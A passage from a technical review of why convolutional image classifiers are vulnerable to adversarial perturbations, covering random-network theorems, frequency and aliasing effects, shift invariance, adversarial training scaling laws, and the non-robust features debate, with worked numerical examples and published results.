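The *singular values* of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest is the matrix's ℓ2 norm. The matrix for a convolution with 64 input channels on a 32×32 grid has 65,536 columns. Because its weights repeat, the standard results for matrices with independent entries do not apply.

Daniely and Mehalel therefore break the input into waves, as in Fourier analysis. A convolution adds up shifted copies of its input, with weights that mix the channels. If the grid wraps around at its edges, shifting a wave doesn't change its frequency, so the convolution never turns one frequency into another. Its huge matrix then splits into separate blocks, one for each frequency. A wave of a given frequency needs at most two numbers per channel, one for its sine part and one for its cosine part, so no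 block in the example acts on more than 128 dimensions.

Each block is small enough to analyse directly. The researchers choose a finite set of directions that comes close to every direction in the block, and show that excessive stretching is extremely unlikely in any of them, with a probability that falls exponentially with the number of channels. There are at most as many frequencies as grid positions, so the total probability of excessive stretching stays small if the number of channels is at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions.

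With probability at least 99%, no singular value exceeds 30, however large the grid is. The singular values also have a lower limit of 0.05 in layers with far fewer output channels than input channels, but the main proof doesn't use it. The waves are only a tool for bounding a random matrix and don't indicate which frequencies a trained network is sensitive to.

### Assumptions and constants

The theorem covers a rather idealised convolutional network:

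- **Depth:** The number of layers stays fixed as the grid grows.
- **Activation:** The slope must change smoothly, which excludes ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that a similar proof would work for ReLU.
- **Width:** The number of channels can't grow too much from one layer to the next, and can't exceed the number of grid positions. Every layer, including the input, needs enough channels for the frequency argument.
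- **Weights:** All weights are independent Gaussian random numbers, apart from the sharing across positions.
- **Final layer:** The last layer is dense, with a separate random weight for every channel at every position.

A colour photograph has only three channels, so it doesn't meet the input requirement. Networks that average each channel before the final layer don't satisfy the last assumption, and the averaging would tend to reduce their gradients.

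The theorem describes how the distance scales, but its constants are far too loose to predict the distance in a real network. For five convolutional layers and a shifted version of softplus, a common smooth alternative to ReLU, the proof shows only that the distance is less than about 50 million, while an input with 3,072 values of at most 1 has a length of at most 55. The actual distance is presumably much shorter.

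### From random networks to trained ones

Training can undo each of the properties the proof relies on. It aligns the weights with patterns in the images, so the terms of a weighted sum no longer cancel and the margin grows. Training also makes the weights depend on one another, so the limit on the singular values no longer applies.

Trained networks may not stay nearly linear either, a question Bartlett and colleagues leave open. Daniely and Mehalel's argument allows the gradient to change by a third, far less than the change Sotoudeh and Thakur measured in trained networks. A single step could still work if the slope along the step's direction stayed fairly steady.

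A few theorems cover trained networks. Montanari and Wu describe one which proves that two-layer ReLU networks that classify their training set perfectly are not robust if the number of training examples is at most about √d, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 images, that is about 55 examples, while the real training set has 50,000. The random-network results therefore show that networks are fragile before training, but not that they must still be fragile afterwards.

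The theorems also give little reason to attribute this vulnerability to convolution. Fully connected networks, which have neither small kernels nor shared weights, have adversarial examples at distances of the same order, and for the same reason. In Daniely's definition, a fully connected layer is a convolution whose kernel covers the whole input. Convolution could still make a network several times more or less fragile, because the theorems ignore constant factors.

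## Weight sharing, small kernels and downsampling

Unlike a fully connected layer, a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, uses small kernels and often downsamples its input. In random networks, these differences don't change how the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation scales with input size. In trained networks, they could still affect which perturbations do the most damage and how much damage they do.

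### A shared filter on four pixels

Take an image of four pixels in a ring, so that the fourth is next to the first. A sharpening filter outputs, at each position, twice the pixel minus its two neighbours. A smoothing filter outputs half the pixel plus a quarter of each neighbour. Any image on the ring is a mixture of waves of three frequencies:

| Wave | Pixels | After sharpening | Sharpening gain | Smoothing gain |
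|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Medium | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 2, 0, −2, 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Alternating | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 4, −4, 4, −4 | 4 | 0 |

Each wave comes out as the same wave, multiplied by a fixed gain. (An asymmetric filter would also shift the wave sideways without changing its frequency.) The waves are perpendicular, so they are the filter's singular directions, and the gains are its singular values. Changing a single pixel by 1 changes the sharpened output by 2, −1, 0 and −1, a change of length about 2.4. An alternating pattern of the same length as the single-pixel change produces an output of length 4, the maximum for any pattern of that length.

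Weight sharing restricts the worst direction for an input perturbation. If every position had its own weights, that direction could be anything, including a change to a single pixel with large weights.

Weight sharing also affects how layers combine. The product of the layers' gains usually overstates a network's sensitivity, but filters on the ring all have the same singular directions, so a wave keeps its shape from one layer to the next and its gains multiply exactly. Convolution thus sets the shape of the most damaging patterns, and whether they grow depends on the weights. For example, two sharpening filters in a row enlarge the alternating wave 16-fold, while sharpening followed by smoothing removes it completely.

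### Attacks with a single wave

In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) proved a general version of this for stacked convolutions with many channels. If the grid wraps around and there are no activation functions, the worst perturbation can always be a single wave, mixed in fixed proportions across the input channels. Normalisation layers and skip connections don't change this.

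One experiment tested whether real networks inherit this sensitivity by adding the same wave to every test image, identically in all three colours. The attacker only has to choose the wave's frequency. A CIFAR-10 image allows 1,024 choices, which the attacker can test using only the network's predicted labels. The table shows the share of predictions that changed, with random noise of the same maximum size for comparison. Wide ResNet is a ResNet with more channels per layer, and each layer of a DenseNet receives the outputs of many earlier layers.

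| | LeNet | Wide ResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise, 10/255 | 5.0% | 8.1% | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| CIFAR-10, one wave, 10/255 | 63.3% | 82.3% | 72.2% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-100, noise, 10/255 | 13.0% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 22.5% |
| CIFAR-100, one wave, 10/255 | 83.4% | 93.7% | 95.8% | 72.3% |
| MNIST, noise, 30/255 | 0.1% | 55.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MNIST, one wave, 30/255 | 0.4% | 90.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

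On ImageNet, the same wave, added to every image for all four networks tested, changed between 35% and 50% of predictions at a perturbation size of 10/255. Random noise changed 8% to 12% of them. White single-pixel changes had almost no effect on any dataset.

A fully connected network with two hidden layers mostly lacked these sensitive frequencies, which supports the idea that they come from convolution. But it also learned different features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. On MNIST, three of the four convolutional networks were almost immune, so convolution alone isn't sufficient. The theory also doesn't predict which frequencies matter. The sensitive frequencies were low and middle ones on ImageNet, and elsewhere they varied with the dataset and the network. Perturbations from the gradient-sign attack were concentrated at whichever frequencies a network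 was sensitive to.

Kanai, Ida and colleagues (2019), in *Absum*, tried to reduce this sensitivity through training. Capping the largest gain of every layer works, but it is slow for large images. Their faster method penalises the absolute value of the sum of each kernel's weights. They reasoned that a layer's inputs can't be negative after a ReLU, so positive and negative weights partly offset each other. The sum is also the kernel's gain for the constant wave, but penalising it doesn't limit the gain for other waves. The sharpening filter's weights add up to zero, so its penalty would be zero despite its gain of 4.

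The method still helped an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10:

| | Clean accuracy | Worst single wave, 10/255 | PGD images made for a twin network, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 94.7% | 11.4% | 18.5% |
| Absum | 89.7% | 53.9% | 26.3% |
| Capped gains | 88.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |

The twin had the same architecture and training but different initial weights. Its results suggest that a shared sensitivity to waves is one reason adversarial images transfer between networks. But Absum did not improve accuracy when PGD attacked the network directly. It helped only when combined with adversarial training, and the gain on CIFAR-10 was small, from 48.8% to 49.4% for perturbations of up to 8/255. So a network can lose much of its sensitivity to single waves and remain just as easy to fool with a perturbation designed for it.

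### Why small kernels might favour high frequencies

*Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024) argues that convolution also influences which frequencies a network learns to use. Many sets of weights fit the same training images, and the architecture affects which set the training reaches. According to an earlier theorem about deep linear networks, training a fully connected network leads to the shortest overall weight vector, with no preference for any frequency, whereas training a convolutional network with kernels as large as the image leads to overall weights made up of few frequencies. Adding layers to the convolutional network strengthens its preference for few frequencies.

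Real kernels are much smaller than the image, and by the *uncertainty principle* of Fourier analysis, a filter that is narrow in space must be broad in frequency. On the four-pixel ring, a kernel with a single weight has the same gain for all three frequencies. A kernel has to cover all four pixels to pass the constant wave and block the other two. If a network has small kernels, its sensitivity therefore can't easily be confined to a narrow band of low frequencies, and it has some sensitivity to high ones too.

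Caro and colleagues prove a version of this for linear networks. It is a tendency that not every kernel follows. The smoothing filter, for example, has only three weights but blocks the highest frequency entirely.

Their experiments compare four kinds of network:

- convolutional networks with small kernels;
- convolutional networks with kernels as large as the image;
- *locally connected* networks, which have small kernels but separate weights at each position;
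- fully connected networks.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), perturbations against the networks with small shared kernels had the most energy at high frequencies. Perturbations against locally connected networks had much less high-frequency energy, so small kernels need weight sharing to produce the effect. The researchers also varied the kernel width from 3 to 32 pixels on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The high-frequency share of the network's overall weights fell as kernels grew, and the difference between small and large kernels was greater with three hidden layers than with one.

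A further experiment held the available information constant. In every CIFAR-10 training and test image, the researchers hid a faint pattern that identified the image's class. They then checked which linear networks learned to use it. All of them reached about 100% accuracy when the pattern was low-frequency. The table shows networks with three hidden layers. The figures for the fully connected network come from an earlier version of the work, *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020).

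| Network | No pattern | Medium-frequency pattern | High-frequency pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shared kernels | 42.5% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Small separate kernels | 42.2% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Image-sized shared kernels | 40.1% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Fully connected | about 41% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

This is the best evidence for the argument. Without activation functions, each of these networks computes one weighted sum of the input per class, so the large differences between them come from the weights they learn in training.

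Ortega Caro and colleagues conclude that avoiding small convolutions changes the frequencies of adversarial perturbations but not the overall susceptibility to attack. In the earlier version of their paper, PGD fooled every architecture, including fully connected networks and vision transformers, on 99.7% to 100% of images. These results do not show whether larger kernels raise robust accuracy.

### How the data set the frequencies

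The same architecture can be vulnerable to very different perturbations on different datasets. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) measured which frequencies in a perturbation had the most effect on an 18-layer ResNet. These were high frequencies for CIFAR-10, but low to middle frequencies for ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller version with 64×64 images. The pattern was similar for other architectures and image sizes.

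They traced the difference to what the networks need to classify the images. When they removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. A network that can do nearly as well on CIFAR-10 without most low frequencies must be getting much of its information from other frequencies. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) note that networks come to rely on the frequency statistics of their training images, and propose a penalty that shifts a network's sensitivity to other frequencies.

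These results limit the architectural argument but do not refute it. Ortega Caro and colleagues found no difference between architectures on MNIST, which contains little useful high-frequency detail. On ImageNet, however, perturbations against convolutional networks had higher frequencies than those against vision transformers. The data seem to determine which frequencies are useful, and the architecture affects how readily the network learns to use them. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also attributes the frequencies of perturbations to both the dataset and the model.

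Filtering out high frequencies is a poor defence. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that perturbations against ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are more concentrated in high frequencies than natural images are, but that removing those frequencies from the input doesn't make a network robust. An attacker can look for errors at low frequencies instead.

### Shift invariance and average brightness

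Shifting an image slightly doesn't change what it shows, so a classifier should ideally be *shift-invariant*, giving every shifted copy the same label. Convolution followed by averaging over all positions guarantees this if the grid wraps around and the network doesn't downsample. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, argue that this invariance can make a network more vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

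Their theorem concerns a single weighted sum of d pixels that has to put all circular shifts of an image in the same class. Average the score over all d shifts of one image. Each pixel value visits every position once and so meets every weight once, which makes the average score

(sum of weights) × (sum of pixel values) / d.

If all shifts of the cats score above the threshold and all shifts of the dogs score below it, then each image's average score over its shifts must fall on the same side. This average depends only on the image's total brightness, so the classifier can separate the two classes only if every image in one class has a higher total brightness than every image in the other. On the four-pixel ring, the images 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 1, 0 have the same total, so no such classifier can tell them apart. When the classes are separable, making all the weights equal is the most robust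 choice.

Suppose each class contains one image. One is grey (0) with a single white pixel (1), and the other is grey with a single black pixel (−1) in the same place. A classifier that can use position can separate them by that pixel's value alone. The two values differ by 2, so a boundary halfway between the images is at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from each, whatever the image size.

A shift-invariant weighted sum must weight every pixel equally, so it depends only on total brightness. For an image with d pixels, a weight vector of length 1 has weights of 1/√d. The white-dot and black-dot images then score 1/√d and −1/√d, and each is 1/√d from the decision boundary. That distance is 1/32, or about 0.03, for a 32×32 image and 1/224, or about 0.004, for a 224×224 image. In the 32×32 case, an attacker can darken all 1,024 pixels of the white-dot image by just over 0.001 each, which outweighs the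 dot's contribution to the total. The dot still looks white, but the classifier now labels it "black".

Singla and colleagues prove that a two-layer shift-invariant network with infinitely many channels and no biases learns this fragile boundary from the two images. The corresponding fully connected network learns the robust one. The finite networks they trained behaved nearly the same way.

The fragility in the example comes from the solution that training finds, not from convolution itself. Suppose one channel keeps only the part of each pixel value above 0.5, another keeps only the part below −0.5, and the network averages each channel and compares the two. This network is shift-invariant, and ordinary ReLU units with biases can compute it. Small changes don't cross the thresholds, so an attacker has to change some pixel by at least 0.5, whatever the size of the image.

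### Tests of shift invariance in trained networks

Singla and colleagues compared shift-invariant networks with fully connected ones on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The two kinds of network had similar clean accuracy, but the fully connected networks kept more of it under PGD attacks, especially with large perturbations. On SVHN, ResNets had much higher clean accuracy than fully connected networks but lower accuracy under strong attack.

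They also measured how often larger networks gave the same label to two shifted copies of an image. On ImageNet, AlexNet did so 78% of the time and the other convolutional networks more than 85%, and AlexNet was the most robust of them to adversarial attacks. Two vision transformers, at 78% and 84%, were more robust than two ResNets, at 87% and 88%. These networks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of shift invariance. Where the paper specifies the attack, it is PGD with only ten steps, and a stronger attack might change the gaps in robustness.

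An experiment with invented data shows when shift invariance hurts. Each class contained 50 patterns of 2,000 values, and the researchers measured the average ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example:

| Patterns | Fully connected | Shift-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Waves | 0.129 | 0.272 |

Shifting a random pattern produces patterns that point in many new directions, all of which the network must put in the same class, whereas shifting a wave produces only mixtures of the sine and cosine waves already in the class. The shift-invariant network was twice as robust on the waves. The waves all have an average of zero, so by the theorem a shift-invariant weighted sum couldn't separate the classes. The network must have found a non-linear solution, which it failed to do for the two dots.

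### Padding

Singla and colleagues also used padding to vary shift invariance within one design. They trained networks with a single convolutional layer on MNIST, using kernels as large as the image. Without padding, such a kernel fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. With more wrap-around padding, the kernel fits in more positions. As padding increased from 0 to 28 pixels, the share of predictions that stayed the same after a random shift rose from 18% to 98%, and robustness to PGD fell. This comparison has fewer confounds than the one between AlexNet and ResNets, but it covers only shallow networks trained on digits.

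Most real networks pad with zeros instead, so units near the border behave differently from the rest and the theorems about waves and shifts hold only approximately. In a 32×32 grid, a 3×3 kernel touches the padding at 124 of 1,024 positions, or 12%. In an 8×8 grid deeper in the network, the share is 28 of 64, or 44%. Even so, Singla and colleagues cite evidence that trained networks with zero padding remain roughly shift-invariant.

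### Aliasing

Downsampling breaks the separation between frequencies. If a layer with a stride of 2 keeps the first and third pixels of the ring, the alternating wave 1, −1, 1, −1 becomes 1, 1. The constant wave also becomes 1, 1, so later layers receive the same input for both. This is *aliasing*, in which a frequency too high for the smaller grid appears as a lower one. A grid of n pixels per side can represent only frequencies below n/2 cycles per side. The standard remedy is to blur before discarding pixels. The smoothing filter, for example, removes the alternating wave.

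*Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba, 2022) shows how an attacker could exploit downsampling. The attacker mainly changes the pixels that are kept, and adjusts the discarded ones to make the change less noticeable. A fine pattern that is almost invisible in the original becomes a broad shift in the smaller image.

How much averaging before downsampling helps depends on the norm that limits the perturbation. Suppose an attacker wants to raise every value in a downsampled image by 0.03. If the layer keeps one pixel from each 2×2 block, the attacker only has to raise that pixel by 0.03. If the layer averages the block, the smallest perturbation that works raises all four pixels by 0.03, which doubles its ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is 0.03 in both cases.

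Aliasing does occur in ordinary networks. *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2021) found that an image classifier didn't prevent aliasing in its intermediate layers, although it could in principle have learned to blur before downsampling. Max-pooling and ReLU can also cause aliasing because they create new high frequencies.

### Whether aliasing causes vulnerability

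The first evidence linking aliasing to robustness was a correlation. Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022) report in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, citing their earlier work, that adversarially trained networks alias less than ordinary ones. Less aliasing may make networks robust, or adversarial training may reduce aliasing as a side effect.

They then removed the aliasing with a pooling layer that computes the Fourier transform of each channel, keeps only the frequencies that fit on the smaller grid and transforms the result back. In an 18-layer ResNet with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under PGD from 7.2% to 10.0% with perturbations limited to just 1/255, and lowered clean accuracy from 95.1% to 94.7%. The researchers call the gain marginal and conclude that removing aliasing is not enough on its own.

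The new layer made a much larger difference to a form of adversarial training that saves computation by using only the single-step gradient-sign attack. This training often collapses, leaving a network that resists that attack but no stronger ones. With ordinary downsampling, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 0.0%, or 3.8% if training stopped before the collapse. The new layer raised it to 36.7%, but an older method that blurs before downsampling, which reduces aliasing without eliminating it, reached only 0.1%. Aliasing may therefore contribute to the collapse, but the result is weak evidence about networks without adversarial training. In *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, Grabinski and Keuper (2023) later found that the sharp frequency cut creates artefacts of its own, and they report better robustness without adversarial training after correcting it.

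Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba obtained larger gains by changing more of the network. They blurred around pooling and strided layers, computed ReLU on an enlarged grid and shifted each channel so that at least 60% of its values passed through the ReLU. These are their results for a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10:

| | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
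| Blurred input only | 90.8% | 29.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Anti-aliased throughout | 87.4% | 61.7% | 25.7% | 5.7% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.6% | 74.7% | 63.9% | 42.1% |
| Adversarially trained, partly anti-aliased | 83.0% | 74.2% | 62.6% | 39.5% |

Blurring the input gave only about a third of the gain at 2/255, so removing fine detail from the image doesn't explain all of the benefit. But besides reducing aliasing, the altered ReLU lets more of the signal through and makes each unit more nearly linear. On this network, the blurring changes alone did significantly worse than the full combination. The researchers argue that gradient masking is not a concern because every step is differentiable, but a differentiable defence can still have misleading gradients, and they didn't use AutoAttack.

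Adding anti-aliasing to adversarial training didn't help against ℓ∞ attacks. Against ℓ2 attacks with the largest perturbation limit, it raised accuracy from 22.3% to 38.3%, which fits the calculation for the 2×2 block.

The interventions are causal evidence that how a network downsamples affects its robustness. They are weaker evidence that aliasing is the reason, because each one also changes the features the network learns. The Fourier pooling layer with ordinary training changed the least besides aliasing, and it had the smallest effect. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, even the fully anti-aliased ResNet misclassified nearly every image, so aliasing can't be the main cause of vulnerability at that limit.

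The two explanations in this area also conflict over anti-aliasing. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) attributes ordinary networks' lack of shift invariance to aliasing, and notes that attacks that only move the image can cut accuracy by more than 20%. Removing aliasing should therefore make a network more shift-invariant. If shift invariance were a strong cause of fragility in deep networks, anti-aliased networks should be easier to fool with small pixel changes, but in these experiments they were mostly somewhat harder to fool.

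## Same architecture, different training and data

Experiments that change a network's kernels, padding or downsampling also change the weights it learns. When the architecture is fixed, any difference in robustness must come from training and data.

### Ordinary and adversarial training of one network

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss, a measure of the network's error on the training images. Adversarial training instead minimises the average of the worst loss an attacker can cause:

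minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of loss(f(x + δ), y) ],

where f(x + δ) is the network's output for the perturbed image and y is the correct label. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so the training procedure approximates it with an attack, typically ten steps of PGD. This makes each training step about nine times as expensive, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

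Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba trained one 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 normally and a matching one adversarially. PGD with a limit of 8/255 cut the first network's accuracy from 93.6% to 0.0% and the second's from 83.6% to 42.1%. The details of adversarial training matter too. The six older defences in Hou and colleagues' comparison all used an 18-layer ResNet, but their accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 19.0% to 46.9%.

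Both networks in the matched pair have the same kernel sizes, strides and skip connections. The better one failed on more than half of the images, but its success on the rest shows that weighted sums and growing receptive fields don't force a ResNet to fail on every image. The architecture could still make robust weights rare, or hard to find through training.

### How far data and compute go

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much more robust a network becomes with more data and more weights. They adversarially trained Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, produced by generative models that imitate CIFAR-10. The real training set has only 50,000 images. They then fitted the loss under attack with the formula

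A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. More realistic synthetic images reduce both B and E.

The formula helped them divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. The previous best method used a network with 267 million weights and reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. With the same computation, a network with 79 million weights trained on more images reached 71.59%. Their best network, with 94 layers, reached 73.71%. Its clean accuracy was 93.68%, about the same as the ordinary 50-layer ResNet's in the matched pair, so adversarial training need not lower clean accuracy by ten points when data is plentiful. However, these networks differ in depth and width, so the experiments hold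 only the type of architecture fixed.

The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, partly because some perturbed images no longer show their original class. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 perturbed images that had fooled the best network. From the answers, the researchers judged that 727 images were invalid because they showed no clear object or appeared to show a different class. If people would classify all the other test images correctly, average human accuracy is about 90.5%. Removing the invalid images raises the human estimate to 96.5% and the network's accuracy to 79.5%. The human estimate is rough because it comes from very few people, but it suggests that invalid images account for only part of the network's errors.

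Closing the rest of the gap by scale alone looks impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as they used for their best network. If another architecture reached the same robustness with far less data and computation, the structure of Wide ResNets would be part of the reason they need so much, but a scaling law fitted to one type of network can't test this.

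More data without adversarial training seems to help less, although the evidence concerns a different kind of attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks' success rate was about three percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in data. But the attacks were visible masks, image corruptions and changes of style, with no limit on their size, so the result is weak evidence about small dense perturbations. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger.

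Zimmerli and colleagues continued training a 50-layer ResNet, without changing its architecture, on images overlaid with geometric masks. The network learned to cope with new mask shapes but not with new mask colours.

### Patterns that a small change can reverse

In the influential paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial training works by changing which patterns a network relies on. They argue that image datasets contain *non-robust features*, patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

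"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any number f(x) computed from an image. If y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a feature is useful when y × f(x) is positive on average, and robust when the average stays positive after an attacker has altered each image to make y × f(x) as low as possible. If the average for some fine texture is 0.3 and an attacker can lower it by 0.5, the texture helps to classify clean images, but its average after the attack is −0.2, so it favours the wrong class. Ordinary training does not penalise a network for using such a texture, because the loss depends only on clean images.

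To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that appear to have the wrong labels:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Pick a new class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as turning every dog into a cat.
3. Add a small perturbation that makes the network predict the new class.
4. Label the perturbed image with the new class.
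5. Train a second network from scratch on these images, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

In the new training set, pictures that look like dogs to a person are labelled "cat". The table shows the second network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
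| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% is more striking because a network that learned from the visible objects would label every clean dog "cat" and get almost everything wrong. The trained network must have learned what cats look like from perturbations on pictures of other animals. When the labels are random, the perturbations might also contain faint traces of ordinary visible features. Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up by Gabriel Goh, who found that such traces could account for a small amount of the accuracy.

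A second experiment kept the architecture and the ordinary training procedure fixed and changed only the data. For each training image, the researchers took an unrelated image and altered it until an adversarially trained network computed nearly the same final features for both. They gave the altered image the training image's label. Ordinary training on these altered images produced a network with some robustness on the normal test set. When they made the images with an ordinary network instead, the trained network had almost no robustness. The robustness thus came from the data, although adversarial training had shaped that data.

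The explanation also accounts for transfer between architectures, one of the earliest puzzles about adversarial examples. If different networks learn the same non-robust features, a perturbation that reverses those features should fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images made with a 50-layer ResNet. The ResNet's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images.

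This shows that the data contain a shared cause, but architecture may still matter. The five architectures differed in how well they learned from the ResNet's perturbations, just as Caro and colleagues' linear networks differed in how much they relied on a hidden high-frequency pattern.

### Objections to the features account

Some adversarial examples don't use features that help with classification. Ilyas and colleagues themselves point to work by Preetum Nakkiran, who designed perturbations that fool one network without transferring to others. A new network can't learn to classify images from these perturbations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. Removing every non-robust feature from a dataset would not necessarily remove these bugs.

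Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise a broader objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, arguing that a truly useful feature should help with more than one kind of learning. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using Ilyas and colleagues' method, then trained networks on them in three ways that need no labels. One of these, contrastive learning, teaches a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's features to measure what the network had learned.

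With contrastive learning, the robust images gave 79% of the accuracy of the original images, and the non-robust images gave only 43%. Across the four kinds of learning tested, which included ordinary training with labels, the lowest figure for the non-robust images was 31%. Adversarial examples also rarely transferred between networks trained in these ways. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

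This result weakens the claim that fragility is a property of the data alone, but it doesn't undermine the explanation for ordinary classifiers, which learn from labels and can use the shortcuts. The non-robust images came from classifiers trained with labels, so it isn't surprising that they suited that kind of training best.

They also found that classifiers trained on the robust images had only limited robustness under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit, and that networks trained without labels had hardly any. Filtering the data therefore improves robustness much less than the original experiment suggested, and adversarial training must contribute more than a better choice of images.

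### Why training can choose a fragile solution

Training can also produce a fragile network even when the data permits a robust one. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks and uses a simple case to show why.

Take 100 training images of 100 pixels each. In image number i, pixel i has the value 10 and every other pixel is 0. The first 50 images are cats and the rest are dogs. The network has one ReLU unit per image. Its output is the sum of the cat units minus the sum of the dog units, and a positive output means "cat". Here are two ways to set the weights:

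| | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each unit on its own pixel | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Bias of each unit | −1 | 0 |
| Matching unit's output | 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| Other units before the ReLU | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of all squared weights and biases | 204 | 101 |

Both networks classify every training image correctly, with an output of 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. In the robust network, the other 99 units are well below zero. An attacker has to raise a pixel by 5 before its unit responds, so no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below 5 can change the classification.

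In the fragile network, the other units are exactly at the point where they start to respond. An attacker can raise all 50 dog pixels in a cat image by 0.4. Each dog unit then outputs 0.04, and together they subtract 2, which turns the output from 1 to −1. The perturbation has a length of 0.4 × √50, or about 2.8. With 10,000 pixels and images built in the same way, the robust network withstands any perturbation shorter than 50, but one of length about 2.8 still fools the fragile network.

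Gradient-based training tends to favour small weights. Once a network of this kind classifies all its training images correctly, further training with a standard loss keeps enlarging the weights. In the limit of very small training steps, their proportions approach those of a solution that satisfies the basic conditions for a minimum of the sum of squared weights and biases, with every output kept at least 1 in the right direction. By this measure, the fragile network in the example, with a sum of 101, is better than the other, with 204. Training wouldn't necessarily reach the fragile network, but the example shows how the preference for small weights can work against robustness. Training favours a large output relative to the weights, whereas a large safe radius requires a large output relative to the slope near the image.

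The theorem covers training images that, as vectors, have equal length and are nearly perpendicular to one another. If there are few enough images, every solution that satisfies the conditions is fragile, whatever the network's width or initial weights, even though a sufficiently wide network could be robust. A single perturbation, added for one class and subtracted for the other, fools the network on every training image. The perturbation depends only on the training data, so it also fools other two-layer networks trained on the same images. This offers another explanation for transfer, which doesn't require the perturbation to contain a feature useful for new images.

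In experiments with up to 1,000 input values and about 30,000 random examples, far more than the proof allows, Vardi and colleagues still found a small perturbation that worked on almost the whole training set. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. These networks had no convolutions, and the results concern only the training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for data in well-separated clusters, training leads to networks that classify new examples well but are fragile, even though robust networks exist.

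Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, proved that on similar clustered data, training finds a network that is both accurate and robust when ReLU is replaced with a polynomial version of it. A robust solution can exist with both activation functions while training finds it with only one. Because the activation function is part of the architecture, the preference for fragile solutions isn't a property of training alone.

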